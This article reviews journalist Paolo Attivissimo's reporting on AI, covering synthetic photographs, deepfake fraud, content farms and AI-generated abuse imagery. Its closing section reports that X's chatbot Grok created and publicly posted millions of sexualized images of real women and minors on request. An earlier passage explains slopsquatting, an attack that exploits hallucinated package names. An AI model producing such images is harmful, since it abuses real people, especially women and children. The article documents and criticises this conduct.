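# Paolo Attivissimo on Artificial Intelligence: Fakes, Chatbots, Hype and Risk

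## Who Paolo Attivissimo is and how Il Disinformatico works

Paolo Attivissimo is a technology journalist and debunker who works in Italian from Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland. His blog is called Il Disinformatico, a play on the Italian words for disinformation and for a computer specialist. He uses the same name for a radio programme and podcast that he began in 2006 for Radiotelevisione svizzera (RSI), Switzerland's Italian-language public broadcaster. Since at least 2023 he has regularly covered artificial intelligence, from faked photographs and fraud to chatbots and driverless taxis. He is a reporter with long experience of investigating hoaxes and scams, not an AI researcher, and he addresses the general public.

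### From technical manuals to hoaxes

Attivissimo first worked as a translator. In *English, please!*, an undated summary of his career for foreign readers, he recalls specialising in English and Italian patents and manuals, a job that paid well and was "atrociously boring". In 1993, when he went online, one of the companies he translated for suggested that he write a computing book instead of translating somebody else's. He went on to write more than a dozen, including a beginner's guide to the internet, a manual for moving from Windows to Linux and a guide to computer security for the average Windows user, and he put the text of many of them online for free. He also wrote columns for computing magazines and, for four years, a weekly article on how the internet works for the sports daily *Gazzetta dello Sport*.

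*About me*, a CV that Attivissimo last updated in February 2024, covers his later career. In it he reports 18 books, and over 100 articles for *Le Scienze*, the Italian edition of *Scientific American*. He advised RSI and the Italian broadcasters RAI and Mediaset on information technology and on misinformation in the media, and in 2016 and 2017 he advised the President of the Italian Chamber of Deputies on "fake news". He also has a column in *La Borsa della Spesa*, the magazine of ACSI, the consumers' association of Italian-speaking Switzerland. *Paolo Attivissimo*, a contributor's biography in the *Apollo Lunar Surface Journal*, the annotated record of the Moon landings that NASA hosts, agrees with his CV on the main points. It describes him as a technical translator, journalist, radio host and "part-time moon hoax debunker".

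Attivissimo's debunking grew out of his writing about computers. He set up the Servizio Antibufala ("anti-hoax service") to investigate the chain letters and scams that were bothering Italian internet users. He later took on the belief that the Apollo Moon landings were faked, which he answered in the book *Moon Hoax: Debunked!* (2013) and in a later book in Italian. He also created a collaborative blog, Undicisettembre, about the conspiracy theories surrounding the attacks of 11 September 2001, and discussed them several times on Italian national television. Until April 2016 he was also president of CICAP Ticino, an association that examines claims of the paranormal and other pseudoscience.

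### How he checks a claim

Attivissimo often gives his audience the source material so that they can check it themselves. Since 2009 he has worked on *Moonscape*, a free downloadable documentary that shows the Apollo 11 landing and moonwalk in restored footage with resynchronized sound. Viewers who distrust his argument about the Moon landings can check the footage. He does the same on his blog. When Attivissimo (2016) posted a talk in English on computer crime, he included a quick transcript so that readers could follow the original. He added his own translation once the speaker had given permission, noted that he had added it after first publication, and asked readers to report any errors in the comments.

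Both cases follow a procedure that most fact-checkers would recognise, which is to find the earliest version of the item, establish its date, and show readers the evidence. For example, if a photograph circulates as a picture of yesterday's flood and an older copy turns up with a caption from another city, the claim is false, and it hardly matters who revived the picture or why.

The procedure has two limits that matter for AI. It depends on finding an original, and a picture newly generated by a program has none. It also works on claims about what has already happened. If a company promises that its software will do something in three years, tracing the source establishes who made the promise and when, but little about whether it will come true.

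### The blog

For most of its life the blog was at attivissimo.blogspot.com, also reachable as disinformatico.info, but it is now at attivissimo.me. Attivissimo was still updating his CV at the old address in February 2024 and was posting his podcast scripts at the new one by 11 November 2025, so the blog moved between those dates. It probably moved before the autumn of 2025, because W3Techs' *Site Info*, an entry in a catalogue of the software behind websites, lists attivissimo.me as running a version of the publishing program WordPress released in July 2025, and an earlier version before that.

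He has long funded his online work through readers' donations, without advertising. He says he gets paid "to publish stuff that's available for free". This frees him from the advertisers he often writes about, though it leaves him dependent on readers who like what he writes. Figures for the size of his readership come mainly from Attivissimo himself, who claimed over 100 million views for the blog by February 2024 and 410,000 followers on Twitter/X. The blog won the Macchianera award, an Italian prize for blogs, as the best at explaining technology in 2008, 2009 and 2013.

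He has never posed as neutral about the technology industry. By his own account he holds "strong and sometimes controversial views" on citizens' rights in the digital age. His CV records that he quit Facebook in June 2013 and will not use WhatsApp, because he refuses to hand over his phone contacts. (It does list an Instagram account, which belongs to the same company.)

### The podcast

RSI's standing description of the programme is, in translation, "Internet hoaxes, scams and viruses", and for years episodes mostly covered those subjects. RSI's *Puntata del 18.11.2016* (2016), an 18-minute episode, has only its date as a title. In early 2020, episodes combined unrelated subjects. RSI's *Jailbreak, hacking, Internet Explorer* (2020), a 26-minute episode from 24 January, covered the unlocking of phones, hacking and the browser Internet Explorer. Three weeks later, RSI's 27-minute *Crypto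 AG, tracciamento Facebook, alligatori nelle fogne* (2020) covered a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA had secretly owned, Facebook's tracking of its users, and alligators in the sewers.

By 2023 he had changed the format. Attivissimo (2023) devoted the whole 30 June episode to one theme, feared abuses of AI that were now happening, and illustrated it with three recent cases. An episode that March had covered synthetic photographs in much the same way. The newer episodes are also shorter. PodcastAI's *Il Disinformatico*, a directory entry, lists five from 14 April to 20 May 2025, each on a single subject and between 11 and 17 minutes long. Three of the five concern AI: people who use chatbots as therapists, AI functions that companies force into WhatsApp, Word and Google, and "slopsquatting", an attack on programmers who rely on AI.

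Attivissimo writes, edits and presents these episodes himself, and he posts the full scripts on his blog with links to his sources. Listeners can use these to check his claims, which was hardly practical with a 26-minute magazine programme on the radio. One script is worth checking in detail, because the scripts are the main evidence for what he thinks about AI.

*Meta incassa 7 miliardi di dollari l’anno da spot-truffa, e lo sa* ("Meta takes in 7 billion dollars a year from scam ads, and knows it") (Attivissimo, 2025) is the script of the episode of 10 November 2025. Attivissimo opens by telling listeners that if they have ever reported a fraudulent advertisement on Facebook or Instagram and nothing happened, there are seven billion good reasons. He then greets them and gives the date and his name. Most of the script retells an investigation by the news agency Reuters, which had obtained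 internal documents from Meta, the owner of both networks. He gives figures for the findings and, in most cases, dates. Meta blocked an advertiser only when its automatic systems calculated at least a 95% certainty of fraud, and below that threshold it charged the advertiser more. In 2023 users were sending about 100,000 valid reports of scams a week, and Meta ignored or rejected 96% of them. He adds that when he reported accounts that plainly broke Meta's rules, the company often told him all was well. Near the end he gives Meta's reply that the documents present a selective view and that the estimate of its income from fraud was too high. He closes by recommending Mastodon, a social network with no single owner.

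The episode is well sourced, but its opening is looser than the evidence that follows. Attivissimo first tells listeners that Meta's executives had decided to do nothing. Minutes later he reports that they had agreed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from about 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That target is slow and perhaps cynical, but it contradicts his opening claim. The title and first lines also present seven billion dollars as income from scams, while the body of the script describes it as yearly income from advertisements "at high risk" of being scams (in translation). A listener who stops after a minute therefore hears a stronger claim than the script supports. Publishing the script is a real advantage here, because readers can find the correction a few paragraphs down. For the same reason, the body of a script is a better source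 for quotations than its first lines.

Publishing the text also brings in a more expert audience. In December 2025 a member of the Nexa list, the public mailing list of the Nexa Center at the Polytechnic University of Turin, reposted the Meta script and asked how public bodies could still justify having accounts on Meta's platforms. Another member, from the organisation AI Forensics, replied that his group had already published similar evidence: more than 3,000 pornographic advertisements that Meta had reviewed and approved, and more than 46,000 for unapproved medicines or with misleading health claims. He thought the proof already existed and the authorities were failing to act on it. The reply does not contradict Attivissimo, but it shows how much an episode based on a single investigation can leave out.

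It is uncertain whether the podcast is still running. Its entry in the podcast database Rephonic, *Il Disinformatico*, described it as weekly, with an average rating of 4.7 out of 5 from 879 ratings and 25th place in Apple's Italian science chart. But in a copy of the entry from May 2026, the latest episodes were months old. One of them was about Waymo's driverless taxis stopping in the streets of San Francisco during a power cut. Metacast's *Blackouts Take Waymo Out* (2025), the listing of an unrelated news podcast, has Waymo resuming service by 22 December 2025, so Attivissimo's episode dates from about the end of that month. Two later episodes are listed, which takes the series into early 2026. The database may be out of date, so the lack of newer episodes does not prove that the series has ended. Attivissimo himself was still on air on 4 May 2026, as the guest in RSI's *Quello che non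 sapevamo sulle AI* (2026) ("What we didn't know about AIs"), a 40-minute edition of the talk programme *Millevoci*, whose presenters introduced him as a colleague and a hoax hunter.

### How image generators and chatbots produce their output

Attivissimo's warnings about AI mostly concern two kinds of program. The first makes pictures from a written description. Most of the image generators that became popular in 2022 are diffusion models. Developers collect an enormous number of captioned pictures and add random speckle, or noise, to each one in small steps until nothing recognisable remains. Usually, the spoiled picture equals √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise, where *a* falls from 1 to 0 over the steps. Developers then train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to estimate the noise in a spoiled picture with the caption as a guide, adjusting these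 values after each error. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise it estimates, and repeats this some dozens of times, with the user's description guiding every step. Some newer systems instead build the picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot builds a sentence.

Either way, there was no scene and no camera. The program has learned what pictures tend to look like. It doesn't normally paste together stored photographs, although it can reproduce a picture that appeared many times in its training material. Early generators relied on these learned patterns and had no rule about hands, so they could get the light on a sleeve right and still give the hand six fingers.

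A chatbot is built on a large language model, a neural network that developers first train to predict the next fragment of a text. The model uses the words so far to assign a probability to every fragment in its vocabulary. The program picks one of the more likely fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. After "The capital of Switzerland is", the fragment "Bern" gets a high probability because it often comes next in the training text, while "Zurich" gets a lower probability, but not zero. Developers then train the model further, on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. Many chatbots now also search the web before they reply.

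The chatbot does the same calculation whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Where the training text contains little on a subject, the likeliest continuation may be a name, date or court case that only sounds plausible, and the chatbot presents it in the same assured tone as everything else. This is usually called hallucination. Later training and web searches make it rarer but don't eliminate it. Slopsquatting, the subject of the 14 April 2025 episode, depends on hallucination. A model that helps write software recommends an add-on package with a plausible name that does not exist. An attacker who notices this registers a package under that name and fills it with malicious code, and the next programmer who trusts the recommendation installs it.

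## Synthetic photographs and the falling cost of forgery

On 15 March 2023 the American company Midjourney released version 5 of its image generator. Nine days later Attivissimo devoted a podcast episode to it, *Midjourney 5, le foto sintetiche diventano perfette* ("Midjourney 5, synthetic photos become perfect"). He told listeners that they could no longer trust any photograph they found online (Attivissimo, 2023). His argument was mainly economic. People had always forged photographs, but a convincing forgery used to be expensive and now cost almost nothing.

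### How forgery became cheap

Attivissimo's history starts with two American composites, in which forgers put the heads of Abraham Lincoln and General Grant on other men's bodies. He dates both to about 1860, but Levin Handy assembled the Grant picture around 1902 from Civil War photographs. In the 20th century, Stalin and Mao had people who had fallen from favour removed from official pictures. Few people could do this work because it took time and talent, and it still left marks that an untrained eye could spot.

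Digital editing made forgery cheaper, though an attentive viewer could still notice shadows that fell the wrong way or parts of a picture that differed in sharpness. Attivissimo thinks it remained expensive enough that most makers of false news settled for real photographs taken out of context. These worked, but they were generic, and anyone could expose them by finding the original.

The generators of 2022, such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion, made more realistic images, but convincing forgeries were still hard to produce. A good deepfake needed computing power and a collection of pictures of the victim, and fully generated photographs had malformed hands, mismatched eyes and implausible teeth. According to Attivissimo, Midjourney 5 removed all these obstacles, because it could produce consistent light and perfect hands from a short description. He called this "the definitive democratisation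 of disinformation" (in translation), because anyone with minimal computer skills could now have ChatGPT write the accompanying text, publish illustrated false news and earn advertising money from it.

The weak step in this argument concerns the reused photographs. Putting a false caption on a real picture already cost nothing, so Midjourney could not make it cheaper. Pictures made to order, showing a particular person doing a particular thing, did become cheaper. But they are valuable to a forger only when no existing photograph will do, so it is not obvious that cheaper generation should produce a flood of fakes. In June 2024 the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN (2024)) reported that AI fakes were a small share of the claims its members had checked around the European elections, although it expected them to matter more in future. Fakes made to order have continued to appear.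 Modica (2026), in *Ai, falsa foto Tajani in versione Maga*, reported one in November 2026 that showed the Italian minister Antonio Tajani in a red "Make America Great Again" cap.

### The arrest of Donald Trump

Attivissimo's main example was a four-day-old set of images by Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat. Higgins had used Midjourney 5 to depict the arrest of Donald Trump, which many Americans then expected. Tompkins (2023), of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, counted 50 images, from the arrest to an escape from jail. In those Attivissimo describes, Trump, his sleeve torn, struggles among policemen, runs from them, and finally sits dejected in a dirty cell.

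In an email quoted in La Voce di New York's *Il finto arresto di Trump fa il giro del mondo* (2023), Higgins wrote that he had wanted to test the program and thought four or five people would share the results. One copy on Twitter had 7.2 million views when the fact-checkers at Black Dot Research looked at it. His first post said that he had made the pictures, but he put no mark on them, so copies circulated without the explanation. EDMO's *Generative AI marks the beginning of a new era for disinformation* called the omission odd, since many fact-checkers add a watermark as a basic precaution.

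Attivissimo thought these pictures were fairly easy to reject, because no news organisation, for or against Trump, had confirmed an arrest. He worried about people who get their news only from social networks or "alternative" forums, where the pictures could encourage QAnon and other violent conspiracy movements.

He also said that image search could not expose such pictures. A reverse image search reduces a picture to a compact numerical description and looks for close matches among pictures already collected from the web. It can find the photographs that a forger cut up to make an old-fashioned composite. A generated picture has no such sources, so he was partly right, but the search can also find earlier copies of the fake. Black Dot Research's *Are these photos of Trump being arrested?* describes a search that led to Higgins and his original caption. A month later, believers in a faked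 Moon landing were sharing a picture of the film director Stanley Kubrick on a lunar film set. Check Your Fact's *No, Viral Image Doesn’t Prove Stanley Kubrick Faked The Moon Landing* (2023) used the same method to trace it to a Facebook group.

In both cases, someone had first posted the image openly, either among other AI pictures or with an honest caption. A careful forger will not do that, so a search will lead only to an anonymous account. Attivissimo's claim is therefore true of careful forgeries, but not of the pictures he chose to illustrate it.

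His claim about perfect hands was disproved that weekend. On Saturday 25 March, a Midjourney picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, with visibly mangled hands, spread across social media. Snopes traced it to a Reddit forum for Midjourney users. Poynter (2023) reported that the picture fooled the newsletter's writer and nearly half of the 240,000 people who answered an online poll. The Decoder's *Fake Trump images herald the deepfake era* was more accurate in calling hands significantly improved. The Pope's picture still supports Attivissimo's broader worry, because the flaw was visible and a great many people never looked for it.

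### Denying a real photograph

Attivissimo argued that cheap forgery also makes it easier to dismiss real photographs as fakes. Anyone photographed in an embarrassing or illegal situation can now sow doubt by saying that a computer made the picture. Someone blackmailed with intimate photographs can say the same, and he thought this might even save the victim.

Researchers call the first of these the "liar's dividend". An example came in April 2026, when NASA's Artemis II mission carried four astronauts around the Moon, Attivissimo's old subject. NDTV's *Shot in studio, AI-generated* reported claims that the whole mission was an AI hoax, which also revived the belief that NASA had staged the 1969 landing. Some deniers went further than Attivissimo had foreseen and faked evidence. Digital Camera World's *Viral photos being used to claim Artemis II footage is fake* described TikTok pictures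 of the crew in harnesses in front of a green screen. The pictures were AI fakes, which the BBC checked with a Google detection tool.

Detection software can also help discredit real evidence. In October 2023 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, published a photograph that he said showed a child's burned body. The commentator Jackson Hinkle ran it through a free detector, AI or Not, which classified it as AI-generated, and used the result to dispute the picture's origin. L'Indipendente's *I rivelatori di deepfake rischiano di fare più male che bene* (2023) cited the case as a reason to think such detectors may do more harm than good.

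The benefit to blackmail victims is less reliable. Denying that a picture is real protects them only if nobody can corroborate it, and blackmailers can use the same generators to make fake intimate pictures.

### Rules and detection software

Midjourney's terms banned abusive images, and TikTok required users to label realistic fakes, but Attivissimo regarded both rules as mere recommendations. Even if every company built perfect filters, he argued, people could run Stable Diffusion on a fairly powerful home computer. They could then make false pictures of anybody with Dreambooth, a technique for training a generator on photographs of one person's face. He illustrated this with fake photographs of himself.

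A later comparison suggests that company rules make some difference. In *Il nuovo generatore di immagini di Grok può essere un diffusore*, written for the ratings company NewsGuard, Brewster and Rubinson (2024) asked several image generators for misleading pictures about the news. The generator built into Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, was at least 35% more likely to comply than DALL-E or Midjourney. But a forger needs only one generator that complies, which is close to what Attivissimo had said about home computers.

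Attivissimo named one detection service, Hive Moderation, which looks for statistical traces that the eye misses. He warned that it was imperfect and that hardly anyone used it, though professional fact-checkers now do. *AI Earth images drive Artemis mission conspiracy theories*, a fact-check by the news agency AFP published by ARY News, examined a supposed Artemis II photograph of the whole Earth. AFP found no match in NASA's official gallery. It then used Hive Moderation and a tool that detects SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google's programs put into the pictures they generate. The SynthID tool found the watermark.

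A watermark is much better evidence than a statistical guess, and finding Google's shows that a Google program was involved. But an image without a watermark may still be synthetic, since a generator on somebody's home computer need not add one, so fact-checkers still combine methods. Full Fact's *‘Photo from Artemis II’ of moon crater with Earth in background* (2026) relied partly on a watermark from Google's Gemini and partly on the terrain, which did not match real photographs of the same crater. In 2024 EFCSN also advised treating a detector's result only as a starting point.

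### How well people recognise synthetic pictures

Attivissimo called the new pictures "substantially indistinguishable" from real photographs (in translation). Experiments published since then have had more mixed results. In the main experiment of *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy varied widely between images. Before the researchers excluded any participants for poor accuracy, the most deceptive AI image had fooled about two thirds of viewers and the least deceptive about 1%. Only 28% of viewers recognised the hardest real photograph as real. Viewers can sometimes tell for certain that a picture is synthetic from a flaw such as a malformed hand, but an ordinary photograph rarely contains proof that it is real.

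Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a much lower figure. In 233 sessions, 165 people each judged 20 pictures per session, drawn from a set of 120 real photographs and Midjourney images. They were right 54% of the time and improved little with repetition. However, Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, and people answered in 7.3 seconds on average, so the title is too broad. The result shows how well people judge pictures at a glance when a forger publishes only the best attempts, though that is a fair description of social media.

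Other research also gives little reason to trust people's ability to spot synthetic media. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which concerns synthetic evidence in court, reviews a large cross-country study in which participants often did no better than chance on images, audio and text. It also cites a wide gap between social media users' confidence in spotting AI content and their actual accuracy. Such figures go out of date quickly, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) presents its results as a snapshot of July 2025, when the two systems it tested people on, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, were available.

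Even the better of the two accuracy figures is of limited use in daily life, because most pictures people see are still real. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pictures are synthetic and viewers are as accurate as in the 2025 experiment. They will catch 38 of the 50 fakes, but they will also reject 26% of the 950 real photographs, or 247. Only about 13% of the 285 pictures they call fake will be synthetic. People who follow advice to doubt every photograph, and judge by eye alone, will therefore mostly discredit real ones. Attivissimo expected guilty people to exploit this doubt.

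### Checking the source

Attivissimo's preferred defence is to check a photograph's source rather than inspect the image. He said this works perfectly in theory, because people can disbelieve any photograph that no reliable source vouches for. But reliable sources make mistakes too. News organisations had already published a fake picture of Osama bin Laden's corpse and a doctored one of the American politician Sarah Palin, because they wanted a scoop and broke the rule of using only pictures of known origin.

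A case from Turin in early 2026 is a bigger problem for this defence because the source was the Italian state police. After an attack on an officer during clashes in the city, the force posted a striking picture of him on its official profile. L'Indipendente's *L’immagine simbolo del poliziotto ferito a Torino è stata rielaborata con l’IA* (2026) showed that somebody had used generative AI to rework a frame from a genuine video, sharpening it but also substantially changing what it showed. Anyone who followed Attivissimo's rule would have accepted the picture. His older method of comparing a picture with the original exposed the changes, but it worked only because an original existed in this case.

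In the same episode, Attivissimo told listeners that they could not trust even their own photographs, because some Samsung phones replaced the Moon in a picture with a better image from memory. He said Samsung had admitted this. Samsung's explanation that month was somewhat different. It said that the phone recognises the Moon and a neural network adds detail to it. Attivissimo's description is too simple, but his objection still holds, because the finished photograph can contain detail that the lens never recorded. He considered this a new level of falsification, beyond filters that smooth skin or redirect a person's gaze.

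At a public debate in Bellinzona on 26 March 2024, Attivissimo argued for the side that saw mainly risks in AI for the media. According to SSR.CORSI's *Intelligenza artificiale, preoccupazioni e opportunità per i media*, he was appalled that anyone could produce millions of false images and stories with very little effort. Alessandro Trivilini, a researcher at the university SUPSI, replied that society could reduce the power to deceive by investing in journalism. Reto Ceschi, the head of news at RSI, pointed to the broadcaster's ethical charter for AI. Attivissimo answered that RSI risked building a cathedral in the desert, because TikTok and influencers also inform the public and follow no such charter.

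Trivilini's condition is demanding. In SSR.CORSI's *L'abbandono del fact-checking e i rischi per l'informazione digitale*, RSI's news department acknowledged that it had no dedicated fact-checking staff and could not offer fact-checking systematically. Its journalists did it when they had time.

### Video

In March 2023 Attivissimo offered video as the other remedy, "at least for now" (in translation), because faking a moving scene well was still very laborious, while faking a single image was easy. He did not expect this to last. The company Runway had just presented Gen-2, which made crude three-second clips from a description or a photograph, and a similar program, ModelScope, already ran on a good home computer. He pointed out that Midjourney had also been crude only a few months earlier.

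The remedy lasted about two years. In May 2025 Google presented Veo 3, a video generator. Ricciolini wrote in the newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore* that its clips could fool even the most attentive observers. Fake street interviews became popular, with invented people insisting to the camera that they were real. *Il Sole 24 Ore* counted over 25 million views for another clip, of the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti. Many viewers shared these clips because they knew they were synthetic, so the view counts do not show how many people were deceived. But Legge Zero, in *Perché tutti dicono "skibidi boppy"?*, described a couple who were. In 2025 they travelled to ride a cable car that did not exist, after seeing it in an AI-generated television report.

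## Fraud, content farms and sexual abuse images

By the summer of 2023 Attivissimo believed that the abuses people had feared from AI were under way. In *Gli orrori annunciati dell'IA diventano realtà* ("The predicted horrors of AI become reality"), Attivissimo (2023) told listeners on 30 June about three recent cases, which he called an urgent alarm bell. Swindlers were using synthetic images for identity fraud, disinformation sites were producing "rivers of falsehoods" (in translation) to earn millions, and software-generated images of child abuse were so numerous that they were overwhelming the people who try to stop them. He said that politicians were looking into these problems at their inevitably slow pace while the damage was already serious, and that it was time to ask whether society could do more than repeat a well-deserved "we told you so".

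### Replies on the Nexa list

Alberto Cammozzo reposted the opening of the script on the Nexa list that morning, and two members disagreed with it. Fabio Alemagna thought AI had changed little. He said there were already millions of cases of identity theft a year, and he had seen no evidence that the problem had become significantly worse. He also said that people had always spread disinformation without AI, and that it appeared daily in mainstream media too. He asked whether anyone could point to effects on society that went well beyond the profits of the people spreading it.

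Governments worried him more, because they could fabricate evidence against political opponents or human rights activists, and a ban for ordinary people would not stop them. He therefore proposed letting everybody have the technology as the only real defence, following the logic of mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine that neither side attacks because both would perish.

Giovanni Biscuolo said he had not heard the episode and did not intend to. He agreed with Alemagna about identity theft, and thought digital identity systems so bad that simple phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords) was enough to steal someone's identity. But he rejected the nuclear comparison, because software is not a weapon. He found it "extremely positive" (in translation) that anyone could now create fakes, and he opposed any kind of licence for using such programs. He also wanted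 people to be free to study how the programs work, not just to use them. He doubted that any law had ever defined disinformation, and the word suggested censorship to him.

Much of this was reasonable in June 2023. Attivissimo had said that the harms existed and were serious. Alemagna wanted to know whether they were growing, and three cases cannot show that. Biscuolo's objection to licences does not depend on the answer, because someone can accept all of Attivissimo's cases and still think it wrong to restrict the tools.

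### Identity fraud and cloned voices

Attivissimo's consumer columns show how well impostors managed without AI. Attivissimo (2022) explained that somebody can clone a social media profile without stealing a password. In recent cases in Ticino, impostors had used victims' reputations to advertise scams to the victims' followers, and a victim who complained to Instagram had to prove their identity. La borsa della spesa's *Nuova truffa dell'anima gemella* (2023) ("New soulmate scam") describes dating fraud by impostors who follow a script and chat with lonely people for months. They never ask for money, but the website charges the victim high rates for the conversation and pays the impostor a commission.

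In another column, *Truffa del falso astronauta, come è possibile?* (La borsa della spesa, 2022), he explained that fake parcel notices are often badly written because this makes victims select themselves. Anyone who doesn't notice the mistakes is an ideal victim.

Both schemes mainly take up the swindlers' time, and bad grammar saves them from wasting hours on people who would never pay. A chatbot can keep up thousands of polite conversations for very little money, so a swindler who uses one can write well and pursue sceptical people too. Anyone who had learned to recognise scams by their spelling has lost a useful warning.

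Generated pictures and voices remove other warning signs of fraud. 404 Media's podcast episode *Inside a Fraud Factory* describes an underground website that sold convincing photographs of fake identity documents. A journalist used one to pass the identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *Il crimine informatico è servito* reports that criminals cloned the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, to extract a million euros from Massimo Moratti and other prominent businessmen.

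The best-known case comes from Hong Kong, where an employee transferred 25 million dollars after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. It started another argument on the Nexa list, under the heading *il futuro che vale la pena vivere sarà in presenza* ("the future worth living will be in person"). One member replied that criminals cheat elderly people face to face every day by posing as policemen or municipal workers, and asked what sort of company lets a financial officer hand over that much on somebody's word. This is a good objection to the company's procedures, but until recently, seeing and hearing several colleagues on a call was a fairly sensible check, and the deepfakes defeated it.

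National totals are less informative than these cases. Creatori di Futuro's *La verità sintetica sta divorando indagini e processo penale* reports that the FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with losses of 16.6 billion dollars. In 2023 the FBI recorded 880,418 complaints and losses of 12.5 billion dollars, so losses rose by about a third while complaints fell slightly. More convincing fraud would produce that pattern, but so would a shift towards large investment scams. The totals can't be used to distinguish the two because the FBI classifies crimes by offence, not by the technology used.

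Biscuolo's view has some support from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which found in 2025 that phishing was still the most common way for attackers to get in, accounting for about 60% of the cases it observed. ENISA also found that criminals increasingly use AI to raise their productivity, so chatbots presumably wrote some of the phishing messages.

Police and regulators now agree with Attivissimo about the trend, though they mostly give no figures. ESMA's *Frodi e truffe finanziarie online nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a fact sheet for investors, agrees with Alemagna that online fraud is not new, but says AI has made it more sophisticated and harder to spot. Prevenzione Svizzera della Criminalità's *La minaccia dei deepfake* (2026), a brochure for the Swiss public, calls deepfakes a fast-growing phenomenon. In July 2026 Italy's postal police, which handles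 online crime, reported an increase in scams that use AI, including romance fraud and false arrest notices, according to Zazoom's *Polizia Postale* (2026). Alemagna could no longer say that there is no evidence, but these sources don't show how much of the increase in fraud is due to AI.

Attivissimo's precautions come from columns about ordinary fraud. ACSI's *Yuka, l'app-semaforo per cibi e cosmetici aiuta ma va letta bene* (2023), a set of three columns that begins with one on a food-scoring app, includes one on holiday booking scams. In the more sophisticated version, criminals break into a hotel's account on a booking site and write to guests, quoting the correct details of their stay. He advised readers to refuse any request for payment or information that arrives outside the booking site's own channel, never to click on links in messages, to use a prepaid card if possible, and not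 to rush, because swindlers count on haste.

This advice works well against cloned voices because it does not depend on recognising a fake. A guest who calls the hotel back on the number from the booking site does not need to judge whether the first voice was real. His advice in the astronaut column, to regularly warn vulnerable friends and relatives about requests for money from strangers, is now less useful because a cloned voice can sound like someone they know.

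### Content farms

A content farm earns a small amount each time somebody opens a page with advertisements. Automated exchanges place the advertisements, so companies often don't know which sites they are paying. In the week of Attivissimo's episode, NewsGuard reported that advertisements for more than 140 major brands were appearing on AI-generated news sites.

Such farms existed long before chatbots, but they had to pay writers, so an article was worth publishing only if it earned back the writer's fee. With chatbots, almost any article is worth publishing. Biscuolo asked what difference it makes whether a person or a program produces disinformation, and suggested that perhaps the human producers would lose their "creative" jobs. It makes no difference to somebody who reads one false article, but it matters to search engines, advertisers and fact-checkers, who have to deal with all of them.

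NewsGuard had identified 49 AI-generated news sites by May 2023 and 1,271 by May 2025. The count is cumulative and depends partly on how hard the company looks, but harder searching is unlikely to explain a 26-fold increase. Attivissimo was therefore right about production. Alemagna had asked about effects on society, which the number of sites doesn't measure, since a farm can make money from visitors who leave within seconds. The European fact-checkers found few AI fakes around the 2024 elections, which gives him some support.

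### Images of child abuse

The quantity of material does more direct damage here. People who trade in images of child abuse gain a practically unlimited supply, and hotlines and police have to examine it to find out whether a real child needs help. Wholly synthetic images take up time they could spend helping real children. NCMEC, the American centre that collects reports of such material from internet companies, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

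Alemagna had wondered whether generated images might keep paedophiles away from real children. Biscuolo doubted that the people who spread them intended that, and pointed out that Italian law has covered photorealistic montages since 2006. He suggested that investigators might use generated images to infiltrate abusers' networks. He thought the new images were a question of quantity more than substance, and could not see how they would make the problem substantially worse. But Attivissimo's complaint was about quantity, so Biscuolo had partly conceded it, apparently without noticing.

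Alemagna's suggestion also assumes that the pictures involve no real child, but many do. Daily Compass' *La denuncia di Meter* reports on a June 2025 dossier in which Meter, an Italian child protection association, describes offenders altering innocent photographs. The campaigning group also warned that such images could make abuse seem normal, which is plausible but not a measured finding.

### Grok

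In early 2026 Attivissimo returned to the subject with an episode on Grok, X's chatbot. According to the episode's description on Rephonic, Grok lacked the restrictions of other image generators, and thousands of users were making terrible images of violence and abuse, especially of women and minors. They asked Grok's account on X to alter photographs of real people, for example by removing their clothes, and it posted the results publicly. Futurism (2026) reported that some of these images put real women in scenes of injury, kidnapping and implied murder.

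Grok's lack of restrictions was publicly known. When X added an image generator to Grok in August 2024, Elon Musk promoted Grok as the most fun AI in the world, which NewsGuard took as a sign of how few safeguards it had. 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) traces the scandal to years of rampant abuse on the platform. This account is close to Alemagna's argument that AI adds little that is new, though the numbers are evidence against that argument.

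Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. They relied on two separate estimates, the newspaper's own and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group estimated a total of about 3 million, including images of men and children, in the 11 days from 29 December 2025. According to itmania.ro, it examined 20,000 images out of an estimated 4.6 million and scaled up the result. By the same method, it estimated that 23,338 images probably showed minors. That estimate rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so the true figure could easily be several thousand higher or lower, even if the group classified every picture correctly.

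The researcher Genevieve Oh separately counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). The campaign group's estimate works out at roughly 11,400 an hour. The two counts covered different periods and probably used different criteria for which images to include.

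### Restricting the tools

X first blamed its users. According to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026), on 3 January the company threatened people who requested illegal images with suspension and legal consequences, but announced no change to Grok. It then limited image generation to paying subscribers, which did not satisfy the regulators cited in Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. The European Commission called the images illegal and asked X to keep the relevant documents until the end of 2026. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access, Ricciolini reported, and the British regulator Ofcom continued its investigation even after xAI, Grok's developer, announced further limits.

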